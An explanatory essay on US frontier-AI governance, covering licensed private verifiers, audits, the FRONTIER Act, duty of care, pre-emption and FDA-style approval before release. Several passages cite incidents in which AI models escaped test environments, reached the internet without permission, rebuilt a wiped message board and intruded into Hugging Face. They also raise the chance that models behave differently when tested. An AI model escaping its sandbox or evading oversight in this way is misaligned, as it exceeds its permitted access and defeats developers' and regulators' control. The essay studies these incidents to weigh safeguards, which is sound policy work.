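Desai proposes that auditors meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose commercial relationships and have their work independently reviewed. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and requirements for accredited auditors would bring such firms more business. Still, the gap in the accord is real. The accord's rules should leave room for specialists such as METR, whose staff may know far more about dangerous models than an accredited accounting firm does.

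### Should private verifiers compete for clients?

In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for private checkers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise them and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

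Licensed verifiers could attract experts whom governments struggle to hire, because they could pay closer to what AI companies pay. They could also change a useless test without waiting for a legislature.

In 2025, California considered SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. Its early form would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. The bill didn't become law that year. This defence would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but a certificate issued carelessly could have made it harder for an injured person to win compensation.

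The main objection is that verifiers would compete for clients by being lenient. Credit rating agencies did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. They were officially recognized, but the banks that created mortgage investments chose and paid them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed.

A simple calculation shows when leniency pays. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients that pay equal fees. If it fails one of them, that client leaves. If it passes the client falsely and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all *n* clients. Let *v* be the probability that the government finds out. The verifier earns more by being honest if

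*v* × *n* > 1

An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 factories a year. With that many clients, the government would need to catch only about 7% of false passes to deter them. But if five verifiers shared ten frontier developers equally, each would have two clients, and the government would have to catch more than half. A verifier with a single client would never gain by failing it. In a small industry, more competition makes the problem worse, because each verifier depends more on every client. Assigning verifiers and paying them from a central fund would remove much of the temptation, but also much of the competition that Clark and Hadfield wanted.

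Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to judge verifiers by their results. That could work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for the government to see which verifier's clients are safer. It would work badly for catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could have a perfect record until the first catastrophe. The government could count near misses, such as escapes from test environments, but verifiers and their clients would then have less reason to look for them.

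### When an audit adds enforcement

An audit makes a breach easier to see. To add enforcement as well as reassurance, it also needs the following:

1. The auditor checks the company against a standard that the company can't loosen at will.
2. The auditor's pay and future work don't depend on a favourable report, and someone else repeats a sample of the checks.
3. The auditor can see the relevant records and send its full findings to a public authority, even if the published version leaves out secrets.
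4. The authority can punish a breach or stop dangerous work, and uses that power.

In Illinois, the company will still write the framework that the auditor checks. METR's staff at Anthropic probably see more than an Illinois auditor will, but no one has to act on their findings. On paper, the EU comes closest to combining independent checks with enforcement, because the Commission can appoint independent experts and act on what they find.

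Checks also need to happen soon enough to catch problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI wiped a message board that its escaped models had been using, and the models built a new one within days of the tests restarting. A yearly audit could have come months too late. Brundage and colleagues recommend constant automated monitoring and a fresh review after any serious incident. In this case, that review could have taken place before the tests resumed.

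The value of an audit also depends on the size of the penalty. In the earlier example of a developer that gained $200 million by skipping a safety test, outsiders noticed half of such breaches and the authority penalised half of those. If audits raised the share noticed to 90%, the probability of a penalty would rise from 25% to 45%. The expected cost of a maximum European fine would then rise from $150 million to $270 million, enough to make the test worth running. With California's maximum of $1 million for one violation, the company would still skip the test.

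## Would a federal duty or approval before release bind more firmly?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois punish companies with fines, but none lets an official hold back a dangerous model. Congress could give a federal agency that power. It could also ban each new frontier model until its developer has shown that the model is safe enough to release. Members of Congress proposed at least half a dozen plans in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

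### The plans before Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would make large developers publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does, but with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. A LawAI commentary reports that Trahan came to support the bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

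In July, the pair and two more members from each party introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Meanwhile, three senators were negotiating their own bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September. The terms in the table come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, so the terms may have changed.

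| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate negotiators' plan (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Each company, in its own framework | Each company, above a minimum that the Commerce Department sets | Congress, as a general duty of care |
| Who checks | Outside auditors | Outside auditors, plus federally licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Still in dispute |
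| Main sanction | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | The government can block a release |
| State law | Overrides state laws on developing models, for three years | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | Overrides state AI laws |

Other members wanted narrower emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to act against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, and would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). On 29 September, the day Trump signed the White House accord, Cruz blocked an AI Safety Board bill that provided for 45 days' access to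 a model before its release. Two more House plans followed in November.

All these bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, because bills don't carry over to the new Congress elected in November. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and persuade new members, and perhaps new committee chairs.

### What the FRONTIER Act would have done in July

The FRONTIER Act would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can comply by following a weak framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them every year. That official would determine how demanding the requirements were. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), calls the rule-making power "narrow".

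The strictest duties apply to companies that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each must hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier judges whether the company's precautions are adequate and whether staff follow them, and it also covers models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't soften the findings first.

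But the company still picks its verifier, so the verifier is still tempted to be lenient. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of a verifier that missed serious failings. Victims of a catastrophe could almost never sue the verifier, though, because the bill protects verifiers from every claim except one for wilful misconduct. The bill itself also sets no penalty for a company that fails its assessment and ignores the advice, although the department's rules might.

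Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If the bill had been law in late May, when OpenAI's staff saw models reaching the internet without permission, the company would probably have had to tell the Commerce Department by early June. The Under Secretary could then have ordered an immediate outside assessment, more than a month before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

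Stopping the tests would have been harder. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model only if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a term that uses SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. Models getting onto the internet wouldn't have proved such a risk. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but it lapses after 45 days at most. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make new findings each time to renew it.

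A company would have good reason to obey an emergency order. In the earlier example, a developer gained $200 million by skipping a test and releasing a model three months early. If it defied the order for those 90 days, it would owe up to $900 million, and executives who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The ordinary penalty of $1 million a day is weaker. It would total $90 million over the same period, and if only a quarter of breaches lead to a penalty, the expected cost is $22.5 million.

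The bill also has a gap that could grow, because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but can't lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, officials will have to go back to Congress for a lower threshold. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, is only partly right to praise the spending test for catching laboratories with little revenue. A company needs $50 million in revenue over three years to face even the middle tier of duties, so a start-up that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

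### A duty to take care before anyone is hurt

The Senate negotiators' plan would create a statutory duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, but a court normally gets involved only after someone has been harmed. Under a statutory duty, an official could act against a careless developer even if no one had been harmed.

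Britain has regulated workplaces this way since 1974. Employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors can order an employer to stop dangerous work at once, and prosecutors need to show only that workers were exposed to a risk. At trial, the employer has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. Deaths at work fell from 651 in 1974 to 138 in 2023–24, although part of that fall came from the decline of mining and heavy industry.

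The American plan might similarly shift the burden of proof. The senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). In July, a company that had resumed its tests without finding out why models were reaching the internet would have struggled to supply that proof. But it could have argued that the incident never threatened a catastrophe and so fell outside the duty.

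A duty of care alone is vague. British employers can consult fifty years of court decisions and official guidance on what is reasonably practicable for a scaffold or a chemical tank. No comparable guidance exists for frontier models, so a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about nearly everything the duty requires. Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would make the duty more precise, and the general duty would cover dangers not addressed by those requirements.

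### Why pre-emption divides supporters of regulation

Federal law prevails over state law in the United States, and Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Lawyers call this pre-emption. A federal standard can be a floor, like the minimum wage, which states may raise, or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* compares the AI dispute to the fight over a national privacy law, which Congress has never resolved.

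The administration and much of the industry want a single national rule. In December 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium on state AI rules. Supporters argue that a developer sells the same model in every state, so complying with fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and forms would cost money without making the model safer. They also note that the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons experts needed to judge the worst risks. And they say a patchwork of laws would slow American companies and help China. A technology trade association put the federal savings from a ten-year pause at $600 billion, but its members stand to benefit from the pause.

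The predicted patchwork of state laws on catastrophic risk has mostly not appeared so far, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. This weakens the complaint that state rules are excessive, and suggests that supporters of regulation would lose less from federal pre-emption than they fear, unless states start passing more demanding laws.

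Congress has been reluctant to give companies this relief without regulation in return. In 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The June draft proposed a bargain in which Congress would adopt the states' main safety rules and stop the states from adding to them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call notes that the text doesn't distinguish this from pre-empting them. The law firm DLA Piper agreed that the draft could override all three laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

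Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum just as the technology was changing fastest. In September, his group and 19 others, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, sent Senate leaders a letter. Their main requests were that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent evaluations be compulsory, and that states keep the right to go further. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

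Other supporters of regulation found the FRONTIER Act's bargain more attractive. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of AI companies, said its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence". States would keep their general laws, so California could still bring its nuisance and unfair competition case against OpenAI. They could also keep regulating how people use AI and protecting children. Even a state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, might survive, because the bill's list of preempted subjects covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports but doesn't clearly cover safeguards.

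The FRONTIER Act's timing should worry its supporters more. The federal duty to have a framework starts a year after the bill becomes law, but the section on state laws has no start date and would apparently apply at once. Companies might then have no enforceable framework duty for up to a year. The section bars states from imposing "new" obligations, so California could argue that SB 53 survives because it predates the Act, but the state would have to win that argument in court.

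The federal bill offers emergency orders and minimum standards, which no state has passed. In return, supporters would give up the chance that a state passes a better law later, and states have so far acted sooner than Congress on AI. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends largely on what Congress would do next. The three-year limit in the June draft was better on this point than the permanent override in July, because it would have forced Congress to reconsider the issue.

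### How approval moves the burden of proof

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model unless the Secretary can show that it is too dangerous. An approval system would instead require the developer to show that the danger was acceptable before release, a difference that matters most when the evidence is poor.

Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a model, *H* the harm from a catastrophe, and *d* the probability that the release causes one. Release is worthwhile only if

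*B* > *d* × *H*

Suppose the benefit is $10 billion and the harm $1 trillion, so release makes sense if the risk *d* is below 1%. Suppose also that the best available tests show only that *d* is between 0.1% and 5%. Nobody can then prove whether *d* is above or below 1%. The model therefore stays on sale if an official must prove that the risk is above 1%, but stays off the market if the company must prove that it is below 1%.

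When Anthropic's tests for biological weapons risk gave ambiguous results in 2025, the company chose to add safeguards. An approval system would take that choice away from the company.

Approval also makes cheating easier to catch. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company skipped a test, but anyone can see that an unapproved model is on sale, so the probability of a penalty, *p*, is close to 1.

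### What drug regulators check

In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. No law had required its maker to test it for safety. Congress responded the next year by making companies submit safety evidence before they sold a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

In 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept replying that the evidence was incomplete, and each reply restarted the countdown to automatic approval. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962 and also made companies prove that a drug worked.

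OpenAI has proposed a federal system weaker than the 1938 law. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran past its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

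Drug companies now go through these steps:

1. They test the drug in the laboratory and on animals.
2. They submit a plan for human trials and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop them.
3. They run trials, usually in three phases that grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients.
4. FDA scientists examine the data, check the company's analysis and the proposed label, and often inspect the factory.
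5. The FDA approves the drug or explains what is missing. Its target for a standard review is ten months after it accepts the application.

About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it, so it accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would never allow in a headache pill. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk in a similar way, but the people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe may never have used the model or agreed to the risk.

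### What China checks before release

China already has a form of approval for generative AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to register services that can influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing them (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services.

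The assessment covers 31 kinds of risk, grouped under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical document from 2024, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of the model's answers, of which 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The company can run these tests itself and submit the results, and officials may then test the model too.

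These checks provide little information about catastrophic risk. A model could pass them all and still be able to break into a power company's network, because nobody has to measure its hacking ability. A 90% pass mark may be workable for offensive content, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a virus. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly address content and security harms, and urge China to require tests for catastrophic dangers. The government's AI safety framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding. The 2023 rules also exclude systems that a company doesn't offer to the public.

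China's experience therefore shows that a government can require hundreds of AI services to pass a check before release without halting the industry, but it doesn't show that officials can judge whether a frontier model is safe.

### Delay

Requiring approval would keep useful models from people who need them. Hospitals would wait longer for better diagnostic tools, and security teams would wait longer for models that find flaws before criminals do. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics pointed out that the decline had started before the law and had also occurred in other countries, but few deny that some patients died while waiting for drugs to be approved.

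The 45-day wait in the AI Safety Board bill is short by comparison. The developer that valued a three-month lead at $200 million would lose about $100 million from it. But much of that value comes from beating competitors, who would also have to wait. Companies also impose delays on themselves, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it halted a rollout over safety concerns.

A fixed deadline limits the delay, but the rule must also settle what happens when reviewers miss it. If the company can then release the model, it has little reason to help them finish. If it can't, an understaffed agency can hold up the industry without ever making a decision. Paying for more reviewers helps more than either default. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and typical review times fell from nearly two years to about one by the end of the decade.

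Developers change their models every few weeks, too often for a regulator to review every change. The regulator would have to decide which changes matter, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring new risk assessments only after a substantial modification.

### Can a regulator judge a frontier model?

Few officials have built a frontier model, and companies can outbid the government for people who have. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must still do the checking at first, because an independent private market doesn't yet exist. The government could later hand some of the work to private bodies it has approved. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

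Even a regulator with better staff would find it hard to rule out rare failures. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a certain side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000 (3 ÷ 3,000). The same rule applies to test runs of an AI model. The intrusions that Anthropic reported in July 2026 occurred in about one in 23,500 test runs. To be 95% confident that a new model's rate was lower, a regulator would need around 70,000 runs without an intrusion. Even then, the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real use.

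A regulator might therefore reject every advanced model if it insisted on strong evidence, or give the public false confidence if it accepted weak evidence. This is the best argument against adopting full approval now. It is weaker against requiring approval only for the safeguards that experts can check, such as whether a test network is isolated, whether thieves could reach the model's weights, and whether the weapons filters withstand a month of determined attack.

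### Capture by large companies

Economists have warned since George Stigler's work in the 1970s that regulation often serves the regulated industry. Large companies can afford lawyers and long reviews that would ruin a small rival. Officials who deal with the same few companies every week, and may hope to work for them, can come to share their outlook. OpenAI's interest in federal evaluation is consistent with this theory, but also with a sincere belief that the risks are serious.

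High thresholds reduce the burden on small companies. If a review cost $20 million, a developer that had spent $10 billion on AI would pay the equivalent of 0.2% of its spending. A university laboratory would pay nothing because the rule wouldn't cover it.

Close ties between officials and companies are harder to prevent. Industry fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on drugs, which speeds up reviews but makes the agency depend on the companies it judges. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because outsiders can't tell whether a regulator is being lenient if they don't know its rules. LaCasse reports that in the summer of 2026 the White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline of its voluntary process for reviewing models before release, but hadn't published the details.

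Approval can also protect companies from lawsuits. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, it let a patient sue over the warning label on an approved drug. An AI approval law would need to specify whether approval blocks such lawsuits, and large developers would have a strong interest in that choice.

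### The race with China

Opponents of approval before release argue that if American models have to wait for it while Chinese ones don't, customers and governments abroad may adopt the Chinese ones. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made the same argument in February against a moratorium on new data centres, warning that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century" (Liccardo, 2026, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*).

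The effect of review delays depends on whether they add up. If a developer keeps training its next model while officials review the current one, a 45-day review delays each release by 45 days, but the delay doesn't grow from one release to the next. It would grow if the developer needed the income or feedback from one model to build the next. An approval rule that covered training as well as release would also slow research.

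The United States wouldn't be alone in making developers wait, since Chinese companies also have to pass a review at home before release. But that review doesn't test for the most dangerous capabilities, and passing it may take much less work than an American safety case would. American law could apply the same approval rule to Chinese services sold in the United States. It could do little about models whose weights anyone can download, because copies would remain available after officials refused approval. Approval therefore protects the public best when the most dangerous models come from companies within the regulator's reach, or when other countries adopt similar rules.

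### Models that do harm before release

Checks at release would have missed the intrusion into Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Requiring them could even make matters worse by encouraging companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where the models can speed up research without anyone's approval.

Drug law avoids this problem by applying earlier. A company can't give an untested drug to the first volunteer until the FDA consents or 30 days pass without an objection. An AI law could likewise require permission before a company trains a model above a certain size, uses it widely inside the company, or tests its hacking ability with the safeguards lowered. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders cover internal use, but a company wouldn't need anyone's permission before it started.

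Requiring permission early also has drawbacks. Officials would see commercial secrets months before release, and they would have to answer quickly or researchers would sit idle. Approving every experiment would be unworkable at companies that run thousands of them. A permit for one kind of dangerous test, valid until something went wrong, would be more manageable. OpenAI might well have obtained such a permit in the spring of 2026, because it believed its test environment was isolated. But the escapes in late May would have suspended the permit, and OpenAI would have had to explain them to someone outside the company before restarting the tests.
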